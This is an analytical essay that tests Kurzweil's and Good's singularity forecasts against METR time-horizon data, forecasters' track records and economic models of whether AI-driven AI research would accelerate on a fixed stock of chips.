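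Hardware is still somewhat useful as a predictor. Neural networks were an old idea that began to work well once computing became cheap, and people who watched hardware expected striking AI in the 2020s, when many of their contemporaries expected it much later or never. Hardware trends seem to be good for predicting the right decade or two. The usual mistake is to treat the year the lines cross as the year of arrival.

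### Kurzweil's record

Kurzweil often cites his past accuracy as a reason to trust his dates. His 1999 book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, contains predictions for 2009. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* reports that he graded 108 of them himself, marking 89 "entirely correct" and 13 essentially correct, or 94 percent in total. On a longer list of 147 predictions, he claimed that 127 were correct, or 86 percent.

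Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, had other people assess Kurzweil's predictions for 2009. In *Assessing Kurzweil* he concluded that Kurzweil could not claim an accuracy above 50 percent. The harshest group of assessors judged 30 percent of the predictions true and 57 percent false. The assessors could not decide on slightly more than 10 percent.

Armstrong repeated the exercise for 2019. He divided the predictions into 105 statements and asked volunteers to rate each on a five-point scale from true to false. Of 46 volunteers, 34 returned their ratings, according to Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* The ratings were considerably worse than for 2009, and *Assessing Kurzweil predictions about 2019* (2020) puts more than half of the predictions in the lowest category.

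Most of the gap between Kurzweil's marks and everyone else's comes from different standards for what counts as a correct prediction. He predicted that by 2009 people would create most text by dictating to a computer. Dictation software existed in 2009 and worked fairly well, but nearly everyone typed. A marker could count the prediction as correct because the technology had arrived, or as wrong because most text was still typed. Many of the predictions also bundle several claims together, so Kurzweil, who was marking his own work, could take credit for the parts that came true.

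Armstrong still called Kurzweil an acceptable forecaster, though one with very poor self-assessment. These were not yes-or-no questions, so 30 percent is far better than chance. The drop in accuracy between ten years ahead and twenty matters more for the 2029 and 2045 predictions, because those dates were 24 and 40 years away when Kurzweil published *The Singularity Is Near*.

Other forecasters' records are no better than his. Armstrong and Sotala, in *How We're Predicting AI*, collected 95 predictions of when AI would arrive. The experts contradicted one another, and their predictions looked much like those of amateurs and of earlier experts whose dates had already passed. Forecasters most often predicted that AI was 15 to 25 years away, regardless of when they made the prediction.

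### Vinge's objection

If Vinge is right that nobody can predict what a smarter mind will do, there is a limit to how far anyone can extend a curve. He ran into this problem as a young writer, when he proposed to the magazine editor John W. Campbell a story about a human with superhuman intelligence. Campbell turned it down, saying, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

Yudkowsky replied in a 2008 essay, *Belief in Intelligence*, that predicting a mind's actions is different from predicting its results. A club player can't predict the world chess champion's moves but can be almost certain who will win. The rating system used in chess puts a number on this. It gives the stronger player an expected score of

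1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where d is the difference between the two ratings. With a champion at 2,840 and a club player at 1,800, the expected score is 99.7 percent, and the calculation doesn't involve a single move.

The reply works in chess because everybody knows the champion is trying to win. If we know that a new mind is highly capable, we can predict that it will probably get what it wants, but we can't predict what the world will look like unless we know what that is. So the reply shows that some things about the future are predictable, but a good deal of Vinge's point still holds.

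The argument applies to Kurzweil's 2045 date but not to his 2029 date, because people are still doing most of the work that leads up to 2029. To reach 2045, he has to extend the curve through sixteen years in which machines at or above human level would be designing the chips, but a trend that human engineers produced is weak evidence of how fast those machines would improve them.

Vinge's range of 2005 to 2030, which has four years left, relies largely on the hardware trend, so it has the same weakness as Kurzweil's dates.

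### A curve made of tasks

Plotting what AI systems can do avoids having to guess what the brain computes. The best-known curve of this kind comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025) and other METR researchers introduced the 50 percent time horizon, which is how long people take to do the tasks that a model completes successfully half the time.

To measure it, METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as each task's length. It then has each model attempt the same tasks, six times each, and fits a curve to the results. In simplified form, the chance that a model completes a task of length t is

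p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where h is the horizon and b sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half. If b is 1, a model with a two-hour horizon completes 80 percent of half-hour tasks and 20 percent of eight-hour tasks.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon is based on how long tasks take people. It is often mistaken for the time a model can work alone, but models usually finish their successful tasks several times faster than people do. A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean a model has an even chance on every two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, and on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded at a third, always failed at a third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from people new to the task, who are slower than someone who already knows the project.

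In March 2025 the best models had a horizon of about 50 minutes, and it had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Later estimates showed faster recent growth. In August 2025 ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for 2025. METR's revised task set of January 2026 gave about four months for models released since the start of 2024. At that rate the horizon grows eightfold in a year, compared with 3.3-fold when it doubles every seven months.

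By then the models were becoming too capable for the test to measure well. METR (2026) raised the number of tasks longer than eight hours from 14 to 31 in its January revision, but the test still had few tasks that the newest models could not do. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored about 12 hours in February, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR later warned that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable.

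METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on November 20, with much longer tasks. The latest time horizon is about one human work week, for models including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives the current doubling time as 3.6 months, which matches the rise from 50 minutes to 40 hours in 20 months, or 5.6 doublings. Extending the seven-month doubling trend from March 2025 would have given a horizon of about six hours by now.

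The doubling time is the most reliable part of METR's time horizon trend. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis with realistic uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time never changed by more than 10 percent, but the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

Progress can be uneven even when the doubling time is steady. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) compared 26 models on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. If anything, this makes the recent pace more impressive, because models have been advancing through the range where difficulty rises faster with task length.

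### How the doubling time moves the date

Suppose the horizon was 40 hours in late November 2026. The table shows when it would reach three longer lengths, counting a work year as 2,000 hours.

| Doubling time | One work month | One work year | Three work years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | mid-2027 | mid-2028 | early 2029 |
| 5 months | autumn 2027 | spring 2029 | late 2029 |
| 7 months | early 2028 | early 2030 | early 2031 |

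The forecaster's choice of row and column moves the date by more than three years, and the data provide little basis for either choice. *METR Time Horizons* predicted that the doubling time would lengthen back to seven months during 2026 or 2027. It argued that companies had made quick gains from reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, but would soon be unable to keep multiplying the compute they used for it. The slowdown had not happened by November 2026.

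The doubling time could also keep shrinking. If each doubling took 10 percent less time than the one before, starting from 3.6 months, the horizon would reach a work year in about 16 months and become infinite after 36 months, in late 2029. An infinite horizon means that the model does at least as well as people on tasks of any length. METR tested a hyperbola of this kind on its data up to March 2025, and a plain exponential fitted much better.

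No one knows which column matters, either, because a measured curve doesn't show which level on it is important. Kurzweil had the same difficulty with the brain. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, at first assumed an AI would need a three-year horizon at 80 percent reliability to replace a company's programmers. After Opus 4.6 he cut this to one year. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, concede that perhaps no finite horizon corresponds to that milestone. METR (2026) is wary of speculation about horizons of months or years, because its tasks are self-contained and most human projects of that length require collaboration.

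METR's curve may also overstate how well AI performs on real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations of the curve with what OpenAI and Google report about AI use by their own staff. At 80 percent reliability, the extrapolated horizon was 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so if the gap stayed constant, real work would trail the benchmark by about 18 months at the current pace. Naam finds that the gap is growing, which would mean a longer delay.

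The November update supports the same conclusion. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff asked models to design new AI evaluations and found none of the results useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model on problems whose answers a computer can check, and progress is slower where no such check exists. Still, the best models have gone from "clearly below the bar" at designing evaluations to "borderline above" in a year.

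### How recent forecasts have fared

In *AI 2027*, the most famous recent forecast, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) describe month by month how AI might automate its own research and reach superintelligence by the end of 2027. They considered 2027 the most likely year, though their median estimates were somewhat later.

In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo 2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65 percent of the pace predicted in the AI 2027 scenario. At that rate, events that the scenario places at the end of 2027 would happen in mid-2029. In July, Lifland and Kokotajlo raised the figure to about 75 percent, which moves those events up to the end of 2028.

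The group's forecasts kept changing. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median for an AI that could replace a company's programmers had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because he had lowered his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. By November, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expected an AI that could replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, mainly because of METR's estimate of how much AI was already speeding up work at Anthropic. In August, their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4 percent chance of a speed-up that large by November.

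Forecasts of the horizon have been both too high and too low. Greenblatt saw a reasonable case for a horizon of 8 hours by August 2025, but GPT-5 reached only a little over 2 hours that month. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster now at METR, predicted 24 hours for the end of the year, with a 20 percent chance of more than 40. By March she considered this much too conservative (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*), and by November the horizon had reached about 40 hours.

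These forecasters had good data and updated often, but they were still wrong by a factor of two to four about a single benchmark less than a year ahead. At the present doubling time, that error amounts to four to seven months. The larger disagreements, of a year or more, are about what an AI with a given horizon could do.

### 2029 from here

In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil keeps both of his dates. He told the *Guardian* that year that AI might need a few years beyond 2029 to surpass the best humans at a few skills, such as writing Oscar-winning screenplays. But the $20,000 bet he made in 2002 with the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor has a fixed deadline. They bet on whether a machine would pass a Turing test by 2029, with three judges who each interview every candidate for two hours. In 2025 the researchers Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen found that people judged OpenAI's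 GPT-4.5 to be the human 73 percent of the time, though in conversations of only five minutes.

The 2029 date has held up well. When Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023, the combined forecast was a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047. Three years later, some of the most closely watched forecasters consider 2029 late. Others have good reason to doubt the date. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six leading models real tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met the standard the organisation expects of an employee.

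If human-level AI arrives around 2029, Kurzweil will have been right partly for the wrong reasons. A thousand dollars buys about a hundredth of the computing he expected it to buy by 2020, and AI developers never copied the brain. They made up the shortfall by spending billions of dollars on machines far larger than he had imagined for a single mind, and by training on human writing. His calculation included neither, so success in 2029 would be weak evidence for his method and almost no evidence for his 2045 date. For that date to hold, the computing that $1,000 buys would have to grow another trillionfold within twenty years, which would take nearly seventy at the past decade's rate.

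## Testing self-improvement: when would AI research done by AI speed itself up?

Kurzweil's first model gives steady exponential growth because he assumed that research speeds up in proportion to knowledge. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion doesn't rely on a historical curve, but it also depends on how much faster a better machine can find the next improvement, which Good did not specify. Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems contribute to the research that produces better AI systems, can speed up, hold steady or slow down, depending on quantities that researchers have only recently begun to estimate.

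### The missing step in Good's argument

Good starts by supposing a machine that surpasses every human at every intellectual activity, including the design of machines. This machine could probably design a better one, though perhaps not if it were already close to the best possible design. But an intelligence explosion doesn't "unquestionably" follow, as Good thought it would, because the machine may need a long time to design its successor, and the successor may need even longer to design the next.

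Suppose the first machine takes a year to design a successor that thinks twice as fast. If each further doubling is no harder, the second machine takes six months to design the third, which takes three months to design the fourth. If each doubling is twice as hard as the last, every one takes a year. If each is three times as hard, they take 12, 18 and then 27 months. Every machine designs a better one in all three cases, but progress speeds up only in the first.

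The philosopher David Chalmers tried to supply the missing step in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010). His proportionality thesis holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If a machine 10 percent more intelligent than its designers can build one 10 percent more intelligent than itself, and so can every successor, then 25 generations multiply intelligence more than tenfold. The thesis rules out improvements that shrink toward nothing, but each improvement could still take longer than the last, so Chalmers also needs each generation to arrive quickly.

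Chalmers's evidence is a comparison between Alan Turing and an average person. He argues that their design abilities differed by a relatively small amount, but Turing's work led to the computer and the average person designed nothing important. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad raises two objections. First, the example comes from a single moment at the very start of computing, before anyone had made the easy discoveries. Second, some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was and designed no computers, so the example concerns design ability rather than intelligence. Chalmers could restate the thesis about design ability alone, but Turing's machines could not design anything, so the example would no longer show one designer producing a better one. Thorstad is right on both counts, and a single case cannot establish a rule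 that has to hold over many generations.

### How much a better mind adds

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) asks what return a mind gets when it uses its intelligence to become more intelligent, and compares the process to a chain reaction in uranium. In the first human-made chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942, each neutron led on average to 1.0006 more, and the reaction doubled every two minutes. It was that slow only because about 0.6 percent of the neutrons emerged late. If the neutrons released immediately had been enough to give 1.0006 on their own, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second. An AI's growth would likewise depend on both how much each improvement adds and how long the AI takes to use it.

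According to Yudkowsky, AI raises economic growth gradually if each improvement leads to only slightly more than one other, but intelligence explodes if the number is well above one and the AI can immediately apply improvements to its own software.

Yudkowsky expects an explosion, mainly because of how human intelligence evolved. *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long to evolve from *Homo erectus* as *Homo erectus* had taken to evolve from *Australopithecus*. Evolution worked by the same blind method throughout, and the record shows no sign that each gain in intelligence was far harder to reach than the last. He argues that if a constant pressure produced steady gains, a pressure that grows with each gain should produce accelerating ones. He also thinks there is plenty of room above the human level, since most people can't multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads.

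The argument gives a real reason to doubt that intelligence is subject to steeply diminishing returns, but it rests on two or three intervals and has no unit for measuring intelligence, and Yudkowsky admits that the pattern is hard to quantify. He also discusses a selection effect: our ancestry may be unusually favourable, because only a species whose intelligence kept rising could ask the question. Success in improving ape brains by random mutation may also be a poor guide to how hard it is to improve software that skilled engineers have worked on for decades.

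Yudkowsky predicted that a mind improving itself without outside help would either stall or improve explosively, with only a narrow zone between the two. This prediction remains untested. METR estimates that AI is already speeding up research at Anthropic, where progress has neither stalled nor exploded, but people still direct that work.

Computer chess led Edward Felten, a Princeton computer scientist, to the opposite conclusion. In a January 2018 post on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, he pointed out that the ratings of chess programs had risen in a nearly straight line for more than thirty years, while both the computers and the algorithms had improved exponentially. If designing machines is like chess, then a machine's design ability rises only with the logarithm of its intelligence. Felten calculated that intelligence would then grow roughly as T log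 T, where T is time. Going from year 10 to year 100 would multiply intelligence by 20, only twice the tenfold increase of a straight line.

Thorstad makes the same point more broadly. He cites a survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues, which found that computing power grew exponentially while performance in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of oil reservoirs improved only linearly. He adds that the best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had grown in proportion to the number of transistors, computers would have become about 33 million times more intelligent over that period, which few people would accept.

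These comparisons depend heavily on the choice of scale. Chess ratings are logarithmic, since every 400 points multiply the odds of winning by ten. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) converts the ratings of Stockfish, a leading chess program, into efficiency. By its formula, a version rated about 99 points higher than an older one needs half the computing power to match it. A program that gains 99 points every year therefore makes linear progress in rating and exponential progress in efficiency.

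Thorstad invited his opponents to name a plausible measure of performance that grows exponentially. METR's time horizon, published a year later, is one. He could fairly reply that hours are also an arbitrary unit. No curve of "intelligence" can therefore settle the question. The feedback loop depends on how much research AI can do, and efficiency directly affects that. If each AI researcher needs half as much compute, the same chips can run twice as many. Felten's objection still applies to the quality of each researcher, but more researchers are useful even if none of them is smarter.

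### Harder problems and slow parts

Even a growing supply of AI researchers may not be enough to speed up research, because good ideas get harder to find. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond where the easily caught fish go first. American regulators approved more than 40 new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by more than 60 percent, but growth in crop yields fell by 15 percent. Thorstad argues that AI researchers would have the same trouble because the problems themselves get harder, no matter who works on them.

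Readers debated this in the Effective Altruism Forum comments on Harris's summary of Thorstad's paper. The best reply was that standard models of economic growth include strongly diminishing returns and can still produce accelerating growth, provided that the output of research pays for more researchers. One commenter answered that Thorstad never called diminishing returns decisive and offered them only as one of five reasons to demand a strong argument. Both points are right. Whether the loop speeds up depends on whether the effect of adding researchers outweighs diminishing returns.

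Thorstad also warns of bottlenecks. If nine-tenths of a process becomes instantaneous and the last tenth doesn't improve, the whole process becomes only ten times faster. His critics reply that AI developers can work around a shortage. When data is scarce, for example, they can use computing power to produce more or look for algorithms that need less. This works when one input can replace another, and how well it can do so can be measured and matters a great deal.

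Thorstad's most general objection is that an intelligence explosion is an extraordinary claim and needs extraordinary evidence. His main target is a very fast explosion, like the one in Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), where one of the book's models has intelligence growing a thousandfold in under 18 months. His demand is reasonable for that claim, but it has less force against the weaker claim of self-sustaining acceleration, meaning AI progress that keeps speeding up even if the number of human researchers and chips stays fixed. Such progress could be fairly slow for years.

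### The condition for acceleration

Bostrom described the rate of improvement as a fraction, with design effort on top and "recalcitrance", or resistance to further improvement, underneath. Economists have a more precise version, which Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to describe economic growth. Let A be algorithmic efficiency, meaning how much capability a given amount of compute yields, and let L be research labour. New ideas then raise A at the rate

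dA/dt = θ L^λ A^(1−β)

where θ is a constant. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

(1/A) dA/dt = θ L^λ A^(−β)

The exponent λ (lambda) measures duplicated effort. If λ were 1, doubling the number of researchers would double the speed of progress. If λ is 0.6, doubling the number makes progress only about 1.5 times as fast, because some researchers repeat or hinder one another's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5 and the number of researchers stays the same, the growth rate drops by about 29 percent each time efficiency doubles.

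Now suppose that AI does the research on a fixed stock of chips. Doubling efficiency lets those chips run twice as many AI researchers, so L is proportional to A. Substituting A for L gives

(1/A) dA/dt = θ′ A^(λ−β)

where θ′ is another constant. Each doubling of A now has two effects. The extra researchers multiply the growth rate by 2^λ, and the harder ideas divide it by 2^β. If λ is larger than β, growth speeds up with every doubling. If they are equal, growth is exponential. If β is larger, growth slows down. The condition for acceleration is therefore

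r = λ/β > 1

The ratio r measures the returns to software research, as the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles, as long as effort has been growing steadily. When r is above 1, doubling cumulative effort more than doubles efficiency. This produces a software intelligence explosion, meaning self-sustaining acceleration from better algorithms on a fixed stock of chips. Kurzweil's assumption of strict proportionality amounts to setting r at exactly 1.

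Here r always means the ratio. Some papers use r for the exponent 1 + λ − β, which appears when the last equation describes dA/dt instead of the growth rate. The two are easy to confuse because both have their threshold at 1, but their values differ everywhere else. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.3, for example, the ratio is 2 and the exponent is 1.3.

People on both sides of the debate often cite evidence that doesn't show whether λ is larger than β. Evidence that ideas are getting harder to find shows only that β is above zero, and evidence that AI helps with research shows only that L is rising. Chip density, a standard example of ideas getting harder to find, doubled about five times for every doubling in the number of researchers, so r was about 5. Denser chips still didn't cause an explosion, because they couldn't do the researchers' work.

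### Ten doublings

The equation also implies that each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. The table shows how long ten doublings (a 1,024-fold increase in efficiency) take if the first takes 12 months and λ is 0.6.

| β | r | Time for the tenth doubling | Time for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.8 | about 31 months | about 200 months |
| 0.6 | 1 | 12 months | 120 months |
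| 0.5 | 1.2 | about 6 months | about 90 months |
| 0.3 | 2 | just under 2 months | about 56 months |

Crossing the threshold makes less difference at first than the word "explosion" suggests. With r at 1.2, the second doubling takes about 11 months instead of 12, and an observer with noisy data might not notice the change for years. With r at 0.8, progress keeps slowing, but efficiency still rises a thousandfold in under 17 years. If the number of researchers never grew, ten doublings at β = 0.5 would take about 75 years instead of seven and a half. AI labour could therefore greatly speed up research without causing self-sustaining acceleration.

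Two fields with the same r can also move at different speeds. If λ were 0.3 and β 0.25, r would again be 1.2, but ten doublings would take about 103 months instead of 90. The ratio r determines whether progress accelerates, and the difference between λ and β determines how quickly. Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* therefore treats r as one of several inputs. Others include how much the first fully automated research system speeds up progress and how far software can improve.

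### Measuring r

The simplest way to estimate r is to divide the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort, but Erdil and colleagues show that the result can be badly wrong. Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55 percent a year, and the number of tests its volunteer developers ran each day grew by 23 percent a year, which gives an r of about 2.4 and implies explosive returns. When they fitted the full growth equation to 255 measurements made between 2013 and 2024, they got an r of 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15, which implies slowing returns.

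The shortcut fails because it works only after effort and efficiency have both grown steadily for a long time. A project with many easy gains left improves faster than it can in the long run, so the shortcut overestimates its return to effort. Stockfish also improved suddenly in 2020, when its developers added a small neural network. Even the better estimate doesn't rule out an r above 1, since its standard error is large. If AI research behaved exactly like Stockfish, with fitted values of 0.39 for λ and 0.48 for β, each doubling would take about 6 percent longer than the last. Ten doublings would take about 13 years if the first took one year.

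For each of four other fields, Erdil and colleagues had only one average rate of progress. They measured effort by the number of people publishing in the field and combined the data with deliberately vague starting assumptions.

| Field | Efficiency doubled every | Median r | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision, 2012–2022 | 9 months | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning, 2015–2019 | 11 months | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
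| Solvers for logic problems, 1997–2018 | 2 years | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |
| Linear programming, 1998–2018 | about 6 years | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |

All four medians are above 1, but only one of the ranges excludes values below 1. The highest figure is for programs that solve logic problems, which improved much more slowly than computer vision. It is high because the number of authors in that field grew by only about 9 percent a year, according to the shortcut's calculation. If people in neighbouring fields contributed to the progress, the count misses their effort and r comes out too high.

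Choosing the right measure of effort is the deepest problem with these estimates. When Erdil and colleagues applied the equation to the whole US economy, they could not reject the possibility that the number of researchers had no effect on productivity. They explain that two smoothly rising curves give very little information about whether one causes the other, so they don't conclude that research is useless. For chess, they found a significant effect, partly because the number of tests went up and down enough to show it.

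Karthik Tadepalli of the AI policy institute GovAI collects the other main estimates in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). In 2025, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson divided rates of progress in several fields by the growth in research effort and got a range of 1 to 4. Davidson and Houlden use 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, also in 2025, estimated 1.89 for language models (range 1.07 to 3.21) and 1.26 for computer vision.

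The central estimates lie between about 0.8 and 4, and most are above 1. This is moderate evidence for an intelligence explosion, but weaker than a simple count suggests, because several of the estimates concern computer vision and so are not independent, and Eth and Davidson's range comes from the kind of division that gave a wrong result for chess. The best data, from Stockfish, give the lowest estimate, but language models are much more relevant to AI research than a chess program is, and the estimate for them is well above 1.

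### Why one condition may not be enough

In the basic equation, research labour is a single quantity, so enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli thinks this is implausible for AI research. The equation implies that some number of first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Yudkowsky similarly wrote that no number of chimpanzees could match a human's intellectual output, and concluded that better minds would matter even more than extra copies. Tadepalli concludes that AI progress has to meet two conditions at once.

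He divides AI research into a large number of tasks. AI can do some of them, and only people can do the rest. More capable AI can do a larger share of the tasks. More efficient AI does more work on the tasks it has already taken over, per unit of inference compute (the compute used to run trained models). The numbers of people and chips stay fixed.

Gains in AI's efficiency can speed up research only to a ceiling, and raising that ceiling takes gains in capability. If AI becomes extremely productive at nine-tenths of the tasks, people still have to do the last tenth, which limits how fast research can go. The limit depends on σ (sigma), which measures how easily more work on one task can make up for less on another. If the tasks can't replace one another at all, σ is zero and research speeds up at most tenfold, which is Thorstad's bottleneck. Tadepalli uses a σ of 0.61, taken from an economic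 model by Epoch AI, which puts the ceiling at about 370 times the human pace. Thorstad's tenfold limit is therefore the most pessimistic case.

Capability alone isn't enough either. If AI learns to do more tasks without becoming more efficient, the same chips have to cover more work and can't run any additional AI researchers. Tadepalli compares efficiency gains to population growth among AI researchers.

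Two ratios express these conditions, and each must be above 1:

efficiency returns = λη/β

capability returns = λμ/((1−σ)β)

When AI technology improves by 1 percent, efficiency rises by η (eta) percent and the share of tasks that only humans can do shrinks by μ (mu) percent. The first ratio is the familiar r, applied to inference. The second is how many times the ceiling set by human work doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. In the long run, the lower ratio determines whether progress accelerates.

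### From task lengths to 49 percent

Tadepalli uses METR's time horizons to estimate how fast the share of research tasks that AI can do is growing, because nobody can observe that share. He assumes that a model can do every task shorter than its horizon and no longer ones. He then uses the time people took on 96 of METR's tasks to estimate how research work divides between short and long tasks. By this estimate, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 percent of the work that only people could do before.

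The horizon grew at a continuous rate of 1.93 a year, doubling every 131 days. Tadepalli credits 46 percent of that growth to better software and the rest to more training compute. Research staff at leading AI companies grew at a continuous rate of 0.86 a year, or about 2.4-fold. Capability returns equal the software part of horizon growth multiplied by 1.31, which describes the spread of task lengths, then divided by 0.86 and by 1 − σ. The result is 3.45, allowing for rounding, so doubling research effort would raise the ceiling about elevenfold.

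The estimate for the efficiency condition is much closer to the threshold. Tadepalli estimates that efficiency grows at a continuous rate of 0.92 a year, or about 2.5-fold annually. Dividing by 0.86 gives efficiency returns of 1.07. Each doubling of research effort therefore makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, slightly more than the factor of 2 needed to keep the pace from falling.

Because every input is uncertain, he ran 200,000 simulations, each time drawing a new value for every input from its plausible range. The 95 percent interval is 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency returns and 0.60 to 8.22 for capability returns.

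| Result | Share of simulations |
|---|---|
| Both conditions hold, so there is an explosion | 49% |
| Only the capability condition holds | 37% |
| Only the efficiency condition holds | 7% |
| Neither holds | 7% |

The 49 percent is the share of simulations that produce a software intelligence explosion, given ranges that Tadepalli chose to cover the published evidence. He warns that it is not the probability of such an explosion, but it does show that the evidence is compatible with either outcome. He is more confident that efficiency is the more likely obstacle, because efficiency returns were the lower of the two in 80 percent of the simulations.

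The capability estimate also has a weakness, because only 15 of the 96 tasks took people more than four hours and the longest took 18.5 hours, whereas METR's latest horizon is about 40 hours. Tadepalli's figure for recent models therefore depends on an assumed pattern continuing beyond the longest task. When he fits the pattern to all tasks longer than one hour, the multiplier falls from 1.31 to 0.52. That would reduce capability returns to about 1.4, which would still meet the condition, but not by much.

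### Why efficiency matters most

Knowing the exact rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about whether the simulations produce an explosion, while exact knowledge of all the other inputs combined would remove 24 percent. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress produced an explosion, compared with 85 percent of those in the fastest fifth. The growth of the time horizon, the most closely watched trend in AI, accounted for almost none of the uncertainty. With METR's newer doubling time of 3.6 months, Tadepalli's baseline efficiency returns would still be 1.07.

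Efficiency matters so much because its central estimate is very close to the threshold and the underlying measurements disagree widely. Tadepalli combined four of them, giving half the weight to a study of falling AI prices by Gundlach and colleagues. They estimate that better algorithms, excluding the effect of cheaper hardware, bring a 3.2-fold improvement a year on graduate-level science questions. Tadepalli gave the other half to three studies of training. Two of them find that the compute needed for a fixed result halves every eight or nine months. The third counts only improvements that help at every scale, and finds a 2.6-fold gain from 2012 to 2023.

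The answer can fall on either side of the threshold, depending on the data used. The table shows efficiency returns recalculated with one input changed at a time, using figures that Tadepalli reports.

| Input changed | Efficiency returns |
|---|---|
| None | 1.07 |
| Efficiency progress from falling prices only | 1.4 |
| Efficiency progress from scale-independent gains only | 0.1 |
| Effort includes compute for experiments | 0.8 |
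| Effort is research and engineering staff across the whole AI sector | about 4 |

The last row uses staff numbers that grew only about 23 percent a year, much more slowly than at the leading companies. Nobody knows which group of researchers produced the measured progress. If ideas spread freely between companies and universities, the wider group is the better measure, and the case for an explosion is much stronger than 49 percent suggests.

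Tadepalli's ratio of 1.07 also relies on the shortcut that overestimated returns in chess by a factor of three. Here the error could go in either direction. AI companies may still be using up easy gains, which would make 1.07 too high. But they hired most of their researchers very recently, and if much of that research has yet to show up in the data, 1.07 is too low. The data also cover different periods. The staff figures begin in late 2022, the price data run from April 2024 to November 2025, and the training studies go back to 2012.

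A model built on standard economics and recent data comes out almost exactly at the threshold, so Good's word "unquestionably" is unjustified. Thorstad's view that rejecting the singularity hypothesis should be uncontroversial is also unjustified, at least if the hypothesis includes gradual acceleration.

The model leaves out some things that would make an explosion more likely. An AI with better judgment than any human about which ideas to pursue counts in the model only as more efficient at that task, although some forecasters expect such judgment to drive the whole process. The model also assumes that AI never takes over research completely. If it did, the human bottleneck would disappear and an explosion would require only the efficiency condition, which held in 56 percent of the simulations. But Tadepalli also leaves out the compute that researchers need to test their ideas, and a shortage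 of it could stop an explosion even if both conditions held.

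## Testing the hardware premise: could it happen on a fixed stock of chips?

Kurzweil's forecast depends on computing getting cheaper for decades, because he bases his dates on how much computing $1,000 will buy. A software intelligence explosion would run on chips that companies already own, so neither the modest pace of chip improvement nor the wait for new factories would hold it back. Tadepalli found such an explosion in 49 percent of simulations, but these leave out the compute needed for experiments, so they don't settle whether one is possible.

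### Three loops at three speeds

AI could improve the hardware it runs on as well as its own software. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the research group Forethought, distinguishes three feedback loops. In the software loop, AI takes over research at AI companies and finds better algorithms, training methods and data. In the chip technology loop, it takes over research and design at firms such as Nvidia, TSMC (which manufactures chips) and ASML (which builds the machines that print them). In the chip production loop, AI and robots also do the physical work, from mining raw materials to running factories.

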